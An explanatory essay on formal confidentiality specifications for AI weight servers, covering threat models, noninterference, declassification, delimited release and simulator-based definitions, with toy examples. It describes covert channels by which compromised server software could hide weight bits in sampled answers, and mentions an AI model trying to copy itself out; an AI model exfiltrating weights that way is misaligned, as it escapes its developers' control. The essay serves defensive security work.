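# What a confidentiality proof for AI model weights can promise, and what model outputs still reveal

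## What does a weight server have to protect, and from whom?

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of their best models without handing over the weights. Customers send prompts through an online interface (an API) and get answers back. A weight server is the machine, together with its software, that holds the weights in usable form and computes with them.

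Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its written specification requires. A weight server seems like a good candidate because the weights are valuable and the basic rule, that they stay on the server, seems simple. The specification must also define how much information the server's answers may reveal about the weights, since every answer depends on them and so carries some information about them. Writing that specification requires first deciding what the secret is and who is trying to get it.

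### From weights to an answer

RAND (2024), a study of AI security by the American research institute, focuses on the weights alone because they are the product of all the computing power, data, and developers' techniques that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would avoid those costs and, by RAND's estimate, pay under half a cent per thousand tokens to run the model (a token is a unit of text, often a piece of a word). The thief would also need the architecture, or layout of the computation, but that is a much smaller secret, and the thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. These prices are dated, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a stolen one matters more here than the exact figures.

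The file is large. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from an AI security firm and the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Storage is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes, so a model of one trillion parameters at two bytes each fills

$$10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \text{ terabytes}.$$

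Rounding each weight to half a byte would shrink that to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Either size is too large to hide in one reply, which is why the volume of outgoing traffic matters so much to the defence.

Encryption can protect the weight file in storage and in transit, but not while the server is using the weights. According to the white paper, methods for computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them are still too slow for models of this size, so the server must keep the weights unencrypted while it runs the model.

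What it does with them is called inference. The server splits the prompt into tokens and runs them through the network, a long series of matrix multiplications with simple operations in between. Out comes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at $T=1$ are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

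The server then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. A pseudorandom generator computes all the "random" draws for the answer from a starting number called the seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, in which the generator combines the seed with the token's position to produce a number $u$ between 0 and 1. The server adds up the probabilities in order and stops at the first token whose running total exceeds $u$. If $u = 0.70$, the server selects the second token, because the running total is 0.665 after the first token and 0.910 after the second. At $T = 0.5$, the first token would have had a probability of about 0.867, so the same $u$ would have selected it. The server appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

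So in theory, an answer is a fixed function of weights, prompt, settings and seed. On real hardware this is only nearly true, because computers round when they add. This means $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits, and the order of addition changes with such things as how many customers' requests the server processes together. The difference usually has no effect on the answer, but if the draw falls very close to 0.665, a tiny shift changes the token, and everything after it may change too. Rinberg and colleagues sent thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API and found that such divergences do occur, but are sparse and clustered at a small number of token positions. A precise definition of what an honest server sends has to specify how to treat them.

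### A server with two weights

The later arguments are easier to check by hand in a toy version whose model has two secret weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The client sends two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$, and the server computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with no seed and no rounding.

Version A returns the score itself. Version B returns only its sign, which is + if the score is zero or more and − if it is below zero. With $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -2$, a client who sends $(2, 1)$ gets 4 from version A and + from version B. The final step of a language model computes its logits from similar weighted sums, so version A resembles an API that returns raw scores, and version B resembles one that returns only the winning token.

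### Three places to attack from

The client attacker has only an account. This attacker chooses the prompts and sees the answers, along with token probabilities if the provider offers them. Rinberg and colleagues' threat model also lets outside attackers set the seed, the temperature, the other sampling settings and the rate of queries. A provider can withhold some of these controls, but the assumption is sensible for a worst case. The client attacker cannot change the server's code and sees only what the server sends.

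The inside attacker controls software on the weight server. An attacker can gain that control through a break-in, a bribed employee or a tampered software library. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds a less familiar attacker, an AI model that tries to copy itself out. The inside attacker can read whatever the compromised software can read and can rewrite outgoing messages at will. Getting the data out is the hard part, because someone outside has to receive it. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume an accomplice who sends ordinary-looking prompts and decodes the data that the compromised server hides in ordinary-looking answers.

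Hardware can limit what an inside attacker can read. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for an attacker who controls everything outside that region, including the host machine. But the program inside still handles the weights unencrypted, and a bug in it can give the attacker the access that the hardware was meant to prevent.

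The co-tenant runs a separate program on the same physical machine, as customers of cloud providers often do. This attacker has no right to see anyone else's prompts, answers or weights, but the shared hardware can leak information about them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of models in graphics-processor (GPU) memory, describes attackers who send traffic through shared connections and measure the delays to learn coarse facts such as the model's size or architecture. Data left in memory can reveal much more. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024, which let a malicious process read another program's GPU memory, possibly including weights. A co-tenant can also change the load on the machine, and therefore its timing, but cannot directly control the server's answers.

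One person may hold two of these positions at once, and a rented account costs very little. We keep the positions separate because "the weights are confidential" is an incomplete claim unless it specifies what the attacker can observe. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) make this point in their survey, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*: a system protects secrets only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. A proof that covers only the text of the answers does not rule out leaks through response times, which a co-tenant could measure.

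RAND instead sorts attackers by resources, on a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that much of the field now uses. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop most professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, and a system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft standard for SL5 in March 2026, aiming to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. An attacker's level on this scale doesn't determine which of the three positions it attacks from, since even a foreign intelligence service can open an ordinary API account.

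### What counts as losing the model

The owner of a weight file may lose its value even if the file never leaves the server, because the owner might want to protect three different things.

What a weight server has to protect can include the file, which holds the exact weights, and the exact function, which maps each prompt to its scores or probabilities. Knowing the function does not always reveal the weights. Under version B of the toy server, the weights $(3, -2)$ and $(6, -4)$ give the same sign for every input, so a client who knew the function perfectly still could not tell which pair the server holds. Different weights can also give the same function in large networks, where swapping two internal units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on attacking neural networks through induced hardware faults, reports that for many kinds of network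 nobody can recover the exact weights from queries alone.

That is cold comfort to the owner. A thief with different numbers that compute the same function has lost nothing of practical value. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) defines this outcome, functionally equivalent extraction, as building a copy $\hat{O}$ of the original model $O$ such that

$$\hat{O}(x) = O(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

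The last thing to protect is the model's abilities. A competitor may only need a model that does the same work equally well, even if its answers differ from the original's, and can train one on the original's answers, which is called distillation. The 2019 paper distinguishes task accuracy, which means giving right answers whether or not the original does, from fidelity, which means matching the original on the inputs that matter, including its mistakes. A good copy can still differ from an exact one. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) recounts a result in which an imitator with all of the original's training data and training settings reached at most 93.4% agreement with it, because training involves chance.

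Protecting the weight file is easier than protecting the function it computes, and protecting the model's abilities is hardest. Anyone with the file and the architecture has the function, and anyone with the function has the abilities, but an attacker can get the abilities without the function, or the function without the file. RAND includes theft, copying and mimicry of the weights in its scope, and lists extraction and distillation as separate lines of attack. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs as a separate asset to protect, because outsiders can learn from them. A security claim that doesn't specify which of the three is protected tends to sound as if it covers the abilities while covering only the file.

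### Why file permissions do not settle it

Operating systems already protect files through access control, in which an administrator lists who may open the weight file and the system blocks everyone else. RAND recommends a good deal of access control, and it stops many thefts.

Access control is not enough, as Sabelfeld and Myers explain, because it restricts who can read the data but not what the reader does with it afterwards. To keep a secret with permissions alone, one would have to grant them only to programs that will never leak it, and identifying those programs is the problem to be solved. An inference program must read the weight file to answer anything. Someone could add a line to that program that steers its choice of words so that each answer carries a few bits of the weights, without violating any permission on the machine.

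A firewall has to let answers through and cannot detect whether an answer reveals too much. Encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't limit what the sender puts in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore ask for a stronger protection: the program that decrypts the weights should do nothing with them beyond what inference strictly requires.

Permissions can also fail in combination. Suppose a server's software may copy a block of accelerator memory into a buffer and may send the buffer's contents to the network. It needs both operations to deliver answers, but if it copies a block that holds weights, the same two operations send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call such cases composition attacks and write that current accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent them. The owner needs a rule that covers the whole path from the weights to the network cable.

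### Specification, implementation, proof

In formal verification, the rule is called the specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a system may and may not do. For version B of the toy server, it could require the server to send the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ on receiving $(x_1, x_2)$, and to send nothing else. The implementation is what runs. A proof shows that every possible run of the implementation obeys the specification, and in practice a program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof.

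Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible run. Suppose a dishonest programmer makes version B behave correctly except when $x_1$ is 48,151,623, when it returns + or − according to the last binary digit of $w_1$. The reply is still a sign, so a filter on the format of answers would not catch it. A million random tests would very probably never include that number, but a proof attempt would fail at once because the program and the specification disagree on that input.

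However, the proof is about a mathematical description of the implementation, which has to match the machine. Engineers usually reason about source code, which a compiler translates into the binary that the processor runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who has broken into the build system can insert a leak during compilation without changing the source. One of their remedies is a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source and compare the resulting binaries bit for bit.

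The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the security claim to hold. "Trusted" means relied upon, whether or not the component deserves it. For a verified weight server, the base typically includes the proof checker, the processor, the AI accelerator with its built-in software, and the compiler unless someone has proved that correct as well. What the base includes also depends on the design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a trusted execution environment on the main processor to isolate their memory, which puts that processor in the base, whereas Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, leaves the processor out.

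A small trusted computing base and a flawless proof do not help if the specification states the wrong property. For example, "only the inference program may open the weight file" is a valid formal specification, but one could prove it of a server that attaches a few hundred weights to every reply.

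## Why does a working inference server break plain noninterference?

A rule that covers the whole path has to describe what comes out at the far end, whichever programs and buffers the data passed through. The standard rule of this kind is noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for groups of users who share a computer. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A machine meets this definition if, for every sequence of commands, the second group sees the same thing when the first group's commands are deleted and the rest are run from the same starting state.

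The definition of noninterference doesn't mention permissions or mechanisms. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, considers this its advantage over access control, because an obviously insecure system can satisfy an access-control rule. The server that attaches a few hundred weights to every reply satisfies such a rule but fails noninterference.

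Weights are data already in memory, though, and nobody types them in as commands, so there is nothing to delete. Von Oheimb, in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, introduced a companion notion, nonleakage, that moves the focus away from whether an observer can detect other people's actions. The more common fix is to compare two runs. In the version that Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, use for programs, two starting memories that look the same to the attacker must lead to behaviour that looks the same to the attacker. For a weight server, the two memories differ only in the weights:

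$$\text{for all } \theta_1, \theta_2 \text{ and all } x: \quad \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_1, x) = \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_2, x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole sequence of inputs the client sends, and $\mathrm{Obs}$ is everything the client observes in return. Whoever writes the specification decides what belongs in $\mathrm{Obs}$, including whether timing counts.

### Why one run is never enough

Many security rules can be checked against a complete record of a single run, called a trace. One example is "never write to the network after reading from a file." In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call such rules trace properties and include access control among them.

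An auditor can't check noninterference by looking at one trace at a time. Suppose the auditor has a trace in which version B of the toy server received $(1, 1)$ and replied +. That reply is harmless if the server would have replied + with any other weights, and a leak otherwise, but the trace shows only what happened with the server's actual weights. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a broader class of properties, called hyperproperties, which includes noninterference. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, with each system represented by the set of all traces it can produce.

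Noninterference compares two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets. A monitor cannot detect a violation just by watching a live server's traffic, because the server holds only one set of weights. A tester with two sets can find violations, but ruling them out takes a proof. Two finite traces are enough to refute noninterference, so it is what Clarkson and Schneider call a 2-safety property. Any 2-safety property of a program reduces to an ordinary one-run property of a doubled program. To use this reduction, called self-composition, the prover copies the program, renames every variable in the copy, gives both programs the same public inputs and arbitrary secrets, and shows that their public outputs always agree.

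Noninterference can miss a leak if its definition ignores whether runs finish. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish a weaker version, which compares only runs that finish, from a stricter one, which also requires that either both runs finish or neither does. A server that freezes whenever the first bit of its weights is 1 can pass the weaker version, even though a client still waiting for a reply has learned that bit.

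### The toy server, and every other server

Self-composition fails on both versions of the toy server. If the first copy holds the weights $(3, -2)$ and the second holds $(3, -4)$, the input $(1, 1)$ produces scores of 1 and −1. Version A returns these scores and version B returns their signs, + and −, so the two copies give different replies in both versions.

Any leak violates noninterference, however small. A client can read $w_1$ directly from version A by sending $(1, 0)$, whereas version B never reveals more than one bit per reply, yet both violate noninterference in the same way.

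No redesign of the server would help. Suppose some server does satisfy the property, and let $\theta_0$ be a set of weights that are all zero. The property holds for every pair of weights, so it holds for the real weights $\theta$ and $\theta_0$:

$$\mathrm{Obs}(\theta, x) = \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_0, x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The right-hand side does not involve $\theta$, so anyone with the software could compute these answers without the weights. The answers would be useless, because in a typical language model with all its weights at zero, every logit is zero and softmax gives every token the same probability. A server that satisfies plain noninterference towards its clients therefore gives them no benefit from the trained model.

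Ordinary programs have the same problem. A login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals that the password is something else. Sabelfeld and Myers add the example of a program that publishes the average of a list of secret salaries. They conclude that noninterference cannot describe the security of any program meant to release some secret information. They want a definition that allows publishing the average but forbids a program from first overwriting every salary with one employee's, which would make the published average that employee's pay. Such a definition needs a declassification policy, which states what the program may release.

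### What changes when the answers are random

The toy server always gives the same reply to the same input, but a language model usually samples its tokens. Two runs with identical weights can produce different text from the same input, so a difference between two answers no longer proves that the weights caused it. Researchers have adapted the definition of noninterference to systems that sample in two main ways.

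Possibilistic noninterference compares the sets of answers that could occur. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes the best-known version, generalized noninterference, as requiring that what the public observer sees be independent of the sequence of secret inputs. In Clarkson and Schneider's formulation, for any two runs there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. If the weights are the secret input, any answer a client might see under one model must also be possible under every other model.

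For a language model, that requirement rules out almost nothing. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Leaving aside rounding and any rule that discards unlikely tokens, every text is possible under every set of weights, so an ordinary inference server passes even though its answers reveal a lot about the model. For example, suppose two models share a three-token vocabulary, and one has logits 2, 1 and 0 while the other has 0, 1 and 2. At temperature 1, the first model picks the first token with probability 0.665 and the second with probability 0.090. A client who sends the same prompt a thousand times will see that token about 665 times from the first model and about 90 times from the second, and can easily tell them apart.

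Probabilistic noninterference closes this gap by requiring every possible observation to have the same probability under both secrets. A working server must fail this test. By the same argument as with all-zero weights, a server that passed would draw its answers from a distribution that does not depend on its model.

A cleaner approach is to take the randomness out of the server. The specification can list the sampling seed $r$ as an input, next to the prompt, so that the answer becomes a fixed function of weights, prompt and seed. The two-run property then compares runs with the same $r$:

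$$\text{for all } \theta_1, \theta_2, x, r: \quad \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_1, x, r) = \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_2, x, r)$$

If this holds for every seed, and the choice of seed does not depend on the weights, then the output probabilities match too, but matching probabilities don't guarantee that it holds for every seed. Suppose a program flips a secret bit $s$ when a random bit $r$ is 1, leaves it alone when $r$ is 0, and publishes the result. An observer who doesn't know $r$ sees 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever $s$ is, so the program satisfies probabilistic noninterference, but for any fixed $r$ the output changes with $s$. The stricter, seeded property is appropriate for a weight server because the client in Rinberg and colleagues' threat model may know the seed or even choose it.

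### How a correct implementation can break a secure specification

Another reason to put the seed in the specification comes from how engineers turn a specification into code. They usually start with a loose description and settle its open choices one at a time, which is called refinement. The code refines the specification if the specification permits everything the code can do. Refinement preserves trace properties. For example, if no run that the specification permits writes to the network after reading a file, then no run of the code does either.

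Refinement need not preserve noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider give the counterexample of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit $h$, with no rule for choosing among them. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever $h$ is, so the system is secure in the possibilistic sense. A program that always outputs $h$ is a valid refinement because it only does what the specification allows, but it reveals the secret every time. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* reports that it is well known that step-by-step development, though well established for safety properties, tends not to preserve security properties.

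The same thing can happen to version B. Its specification so far requires + when the score is exactly zero, but suppose its author had thought that case unimportant and allowed either sign. The input $(0, 0)$ scores zero whatever the weights are, so the specification would allow both replies for every model and leak nothing on this input in the possibilistic sense. A programmer could then write a server that keeps a counter and answers each $(0, 0)$ with the next binary digit of the weights, using + for 1 and − for 0. Every reply would obey the specification, yet a client who sent $(0, 0)$ often enough would get both weights in full.

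A language model offers far more room for this. If the specification only requires an answer to be some text the model could have produced, then nearly any text satisfies it, including text that encodes the weight file. An explicit seed removes that freedom because only one answer is correct for each combination of weights, prompt and seed. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement does preserve safety hyperproperties. These include observational determinism, which requires the system to look deterministic to the public observer, but not generalized noninterference.

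The seed has to come from a source the server's software cannot influence. A server that picks its own seeds can send hidden bits by trying new seeds until the sampled answer encodes them. If each answer is equally likely to encode any byte value, hiding one byte takes 256 attempts on average. If rounding makes the answer depend on the order of addition, the specification should fix that order or make it another input. Any tolerance for rounding gives dishonest software a choice it could use to send data.

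### Noninterference for everyone except the client

The argument about all-zero weights rules out noninterference only for observers who must receive useful answers, and most observers of a weight server don't need them. For a co-tenant, an administrator reading a status page, or the company that runs the storage system, the property can stay the same, with $\mathrm{Obs}$ replaced by what that observer sees. For the administrator, this means that changing the weights must not change anything on the status page.

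Someone watching the network cable sees only encrypted packets, but a longer answer needs more of them, and the length of an answer depends on the weights. The designer has to either pad the traffic to a fixed size or state in the specification that this observer learns the answer's length. A co-tenant who has an account also sees the answers.

The designer can require that information about the weights reach the client only through one named component inside the server. Goguen and Meseguer called such policies channel control. Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages on their way to a network. Plaintext messages arrive on the red side. Their bodies must pass through the encryption unit, while their headers, which the network must be able to read, go through a bypass. The black side reassembles the headers and encrypted bodies and sends them out. Red may influence both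 units, and both may influence black, but red must not influence black directly. The permissions are intransitive, meaning that allowing flows from A to B and from B to C does not allow a direct flow from A to C.

Rushby points out that plain noninterference cannot express the rule that red may reach black only through the encryption unit. Forbidding red to interfere with black would also forbid the flow through the encryption unit, and allowing the interference would allow every other route too. He adopts a definition from earlier work by Haigh and Young that changes which actions to delete from the sequence. It keeps an action if later actions by permitted intermediaries could have carried its effects to the observer. It deletes all other actions that the policy bars from influencing the observer, and the observer must see no difference.

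A weight server's policy can allow the weight store to directly influence only a release component, which can then influence the client. Under this policy, loading a model counts as an action.

| What happens before the client looks | What remains after deletion | What the client's view may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| load model 1 | nothing | neither model |
| load model 1, release | load model 1, release | model 1 |
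| load model 1, release, load model 2 | load model 1, release | model 1 only |

In the last row, the second model is already in memory, but nothing the client sees may depend on it until the release component acts again.

Checking every possible sequence is infeasible, so Rushby proved an "unwinding" theorem that reduces the task to conditions on single steps. Each component has a view, the part of the machine's state that it can see. The output a component gets must depend only on its view. If one component may not directly influence another, its actions must leave the other's view unchanged. When an action does change a component's view, the change may depend only on that view and the view of the component that acted. Rushby had the proof checked by machine, and several large projects have since verified policies of this kind for separation kernels, small operating systems that keep programs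 apart.

Van der Meyden (2007), in *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?*, argued that the definition of intransitive noninterference allows flows that contradict its purpose. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) explains that those flows concern the order of events. Suppose a server has two release components, one for answers and one for billing, and each receives data from its own internal process. Neither component can determine which process acted first. Once both have sent something, the deletion rule keeps all the actions in their original order, so the definition lets the client's view depend on an order that neither component could determine. This violates the intuition, stated in van der Meyden's *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (2008), that an observer should know about others only what those allowed to influence it could work out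 by pooling their information.

Van der Meyden's stronger definition, TA-security, rules out such cases. The change has little practical effect, because he also showed that Rushby's step-by-step conditions are sound and complete for TA-security. Anyone who proved a system secure by checking those conditions had already proved the stronger property.

Neither definition limits what the release component may send. In the toy server, it could compute the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ or answer every input with $(3, -2)$, and the policy would hold either way because everything went through the named component. Rushby makes the same point about his encryption device in a footnote, calling the specification of what the two units must do "a separate problem". Goguen and Meseguer excluded from the start what an observer can infer, by logic or statistics, from information the observer is allowed to have.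 A client who studies a model's answers to learn about its weights is making that kind of inference.

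## How can a specification state what the server may release?

The release component needs a rule for what it may send. Declassification is the deliberate release of information that depends on a secret, and researchers have proposed many definitions of when it is safe. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort these definitions by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

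For a weight server, "what" might mean the chosen token but not the logits behind it. The channel-control policy covers "where" by making the release component the only way out. "When" can refer to an event. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a seller who releases a software key only after payment, and a weight server might similarly send an answer only after a content filter has approved it. "When" can also refer to computing time, as in a guarantee that nobody can extract the secret quickly.

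Designers easily overlook the question of who controls a release. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a policy that lets a shop record four digits of a credit card number at each purchase but doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who picks different digits each time can collect the whole number. An API that reports the probabilities of five tokens per answer has the same gap if the client can choose the tokens. Robust declassification closes this gap by requiring that an attacker cannot influence what a system releases or whether it releases anything.

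Answering one question well does not make up for leaving another unanswered. Askarov, Barthe and colleagues (2008), in *Report on safe information release*, compare the task to defending a perimeter, where an attacker will use the weakest side.

The release function, $F$, takes the weights, a prompt with its settings, and a seed, and returns the exact value the server may send. For version B of the toy server, $F$ returns the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$.

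### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers propose a definition called delimited release. The programmer marks certain expressions as escape hatches, whose values may become public. The definition compares two runs that start with the same public data but different secrets. If every escape hatch has the same value in both starting memories, the attacker must see the same behaviour in both runs. Otherwise, the definition sets no condition on that pair.

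For a weight server, $F$ takes the place of the escape hatches. Let $q$ be the list of queries the client makes, $(x_1, r_1)$ to $(x_n, r_n)$, each with its prompt and seed. For all weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and every list $q$:

$$\text{if } F(\theta_1, x_i, r_i) = F(\theta_2, x_i, r_i) \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n, \text{ then } \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_1, q) = \mathrm{Obs}(\theta_2, q).$$

If $F$ always returns the same value, the condition after "if" always holds and the property becomes plain noninterference. The property can still be proved by self-composition, and the prover may assume that $F$ returns the same value for both copies.

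Suppose a client of version B sends $(1, 1)$. The weights $(3, -2)$ and $(3, -4)$ give + and −, so the server may behave differently for them. The weights $(3, -2)$ and $(5, -1)$ both give +, so everything the client sees must be identical for those two, including error messages and the length of the reply. A server that attached the last digit of $w_1$ to its reply would violate this requirement.

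### Laundering

The function $F$ has to apply to the weights as the owner loaded them. Otherwise a program could change the weights and then pass the result through $F$. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack, and the program that overwrites the salaries before averaging them is an example.

Delimited release rules this out. Suppose two employees earn 2 and 3 in one run, and 3 and 2 in the other. The true average is 2.5 in both runs, so the definition requires the same output in both. But the dishonest program copies the first employee's salary over the second's, so it publishes 2 in one run and 3 in the other.

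Version B can launder its weights in a similar way. Suppose the server subtracts 4 from $w_1$ before it answers the query $(1, 0)$. With weights $(3, -2)$ it replies −, and with $(6, -4)$ it replies +. An honest server would reply + for both, and no sequence of honest replies could distinguish the two pairs. The dishonest server reveals the difference in one reply. That reply is still a sign, and a policy that covers only "where" would accept it because it comes from the release component.

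Sabelfeld and Myers enforce their definition by automatically checking the program text. The main rule is that a program may not update a variable before declassifying an expression that uses it. For a weight server, this means nothing may write to the weights after loading, which is fairly simple to prove.

The rule also rejects some harmless programs. One example, from Smith's *Declassification predicates for controlled information release*, is a program that adds a bonus of up to 10% to each salary at a company before publishing the average. The rule would likewise reject a server that rounds its weights to fewer bits after loading them. One solution is to define $F$ on the rounded weights. Smith instead attaches a condition to the point of release, which relates the published value to the original secrets. In the salary example, the published average must lie between the old average and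 110% of it. Smith shows how to check such conditions in Dafny, a program verifier.

Delimited release does not control where a release happens. Smith describes a program that copies a secret to a public output before reaching the statement that marks the secret as releasable. The program satisfies delimited release because the definition restricts only which values become public. A weight server therefore also needs the channel-control policy.

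### What the client knows after each answer

A client usually chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. *Gradual Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) defines such an observer's knowledge as the set of secrets consistent with everything seen so far. A new observation can remove secrets from this set but never add any. A program satisfies gradual release if the set shrinks only at events that the program marks as releases.

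Suppose a client of version B knows that both weights are whole numbers from −4 to 4, which leaves 81 possible pairs. The true weights are $(3, -2)$.

| Query | Reply | Pairs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | 81 |
| $(1, 0)$ | + | 45 |
| $(0, 1)$ | − | 20 |
| $(1, 1)$ | + | 10 |
| $(2, 3)$ | + | 5 |
| $(3, 5)$ | − | 1 |

Gradual release applies to everything the client observes between these replies. If the server sends a status message after the third reply, that message must not rule out any of the ten pairs.

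Askarov and Sabelfeld classify gradual release as primarily a "where" policy, because it restricts which events may reveal something but not how much each one reveals. A server that answered the first query with both weights would satisfy it. They suggest combining it with escape hatches, so that each step reveals no more than the permitted expression does. For a weight server with true weights $\theta$, let $K_n$ be the set of weights still possible after $n$ queries. The combined rule is

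$$K_n \supseteq \{\theta' \in K_{n-1} : F(\theta', x_n, r_n) = F(\theta, x_n, r_n)\}.$$

In words, an answer may rule out only weights for which $F$ would have given a different answer. After the second query in the table, the set must still contain all 20 pairs.

The delimited-release formula above also covers clients who choose each query based on earlier answers, provided that the listed seeds are the server's only source of randomness. Suppose $F$ gives the same output for two sets of weights on the first query. The client then sees the same response in both cases and picks the same second query, and the same reasoning applies to each later query. This argument relies on the formula holding for every list of queries, including short ones. A server that answered query 1 with information the client only requests in query 5 would violate the formula on the list containing query 1 alone.

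### The ideal box

Cryptographers often specify security by comparing a real system with an imaginary one. Here the imaginary system is a box that holds the weights $\theta$, accepts a prompt $x$ and a seed $r$, returns the output $F(\theta, x, r)$, and does nothing else. The real server is secure if the client learns no more from it than from the box.

To make this precise, cryptographers ask for a simulator, a program that gets the client's queries and the box's answers but not the weights. It must produce a convincing imitation of everything the client observes:

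$$\mathrm{Obs}(\theta, q) \approx \mathrm{Sim}\big(q,\ F(\theta, x_1, r_1), \dots, F(\theta, x_n, r_n)\big)$$

The sign $\approx$ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. If such a simulator exists, the client could run it, so the client could work out from the box anything it can work out from the real server. The same simulator has to work for all weights, because otherwise its author could write the weights into it.

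If a server satisfies delimited release, the client's observations are a function of only the queries and the permitted answers. The ideal box also requires that an efficient program can compute that function without knowing the weights.

This matters when the policy permits the server to release something encrypted. Suppose the server may send an encrypted backup of its weights, always under the same key, over a line the client can watch. Two different weight files must have different encryptions, or they could not both be decrypted correctly. Delimited release restricts the server only on pairs of files whose permitted outputs agree, and here no two different files do. It would therefore accept a server that sends the unencrypted file alongside the backup. Sabelfeld and Sands point out this flaw for encryption and hashing, and list delimited release among the definitions under which a permitted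 release can mask another leak. The ideal-box definition rejects this server because a simulator without the key cannot produce the unencrypted file.

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to define security for split inference, in which a trusted machine and an untrusted one run a model together. It writes each weight matrix as a sum, $W = W^C + W^D$. The trusted machine keeps $W^C$, and the untrusted machine multiplies by $W^D$, which is most of the computation. If the trusted machine sent each layer's input $a$ openly, the untrusted machine could collect enough inputs and outputs to solve for $W$. So in every layer after the first, whose input is the prompt itself, the trusted machine adds a random mask $m$ and sends $a + m$. The untrusted machine returns $W^D(a + m)$, and the trusted machine subtracts $W^D m$, which it computed in advance.

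All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, so $a + m$ looks like uniformly random numbers to anyone who doesn't know $m$. The simulator therefore replaces each masked message with random numbers. Its only other inputs are the prompt, the model's output and the untrusted machine's own share of the weights. Read literally, the definition allows a simulator with the weights built in, because the simulator can be chosen after the model is fixed. The simulator that Jain and colleagues construct does not have the weights built in.

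### Definitions based on games

Cryptographers also define security through games between an attacker and a referee. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines such games for a different setting, in which a developer gives users a disguised copy of the weights to run on their own machines.

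In the weight-recovery game, the attacker gets the disguised copy and wins by producing weights close to the original weights. The efficient-inference game is for schemes that deliberately make the disguised copy slow to run. The attacker wins by getting the same answers with less computation. In the indistinguishability game, the referee trains two different models on the same data and disguises one of them. The attacker sees both original models and the disguised copy, and has to say which model was disguised.

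Yang and colleagues prove that security in the indistinguishability game implies security in the weight-recovery game. Security in the efficient-inference game also implies it, if recovering the weights and running them takes much less computation than running the disguised copy. They then attack TaylorMLP, a scheme that replaces some of the weights with coefficients of a Taylor series. On six models, they recover at least 99.76% of the disguised weights to within 1%, for at most $0.22 of computing time per model. TaylorMLP is therefore insecure in the weight-recovery game and, by the two implications above, in the other two games as well.

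None of these games suits a weight server as it stands. Preventing weight recovery is not enough, because a client could copy the server's function exactly without recovering its weights. The server could then count as secure after losing everything of practical value. Yang and colleagues themselves consider weight-recovery security too weak to be useful in practice, except for showing that a scheme is badly broken.

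Indistinguishability, by contrast, is too strong a requirement. An attacker who holds both original models can look for a prompt on which their outputs differ, send it to the server and compare the response with theirs. The same attack works against any correct weight release scheme, because the disguised copy must behave like its original. It would fail only if the two models behaved identically.

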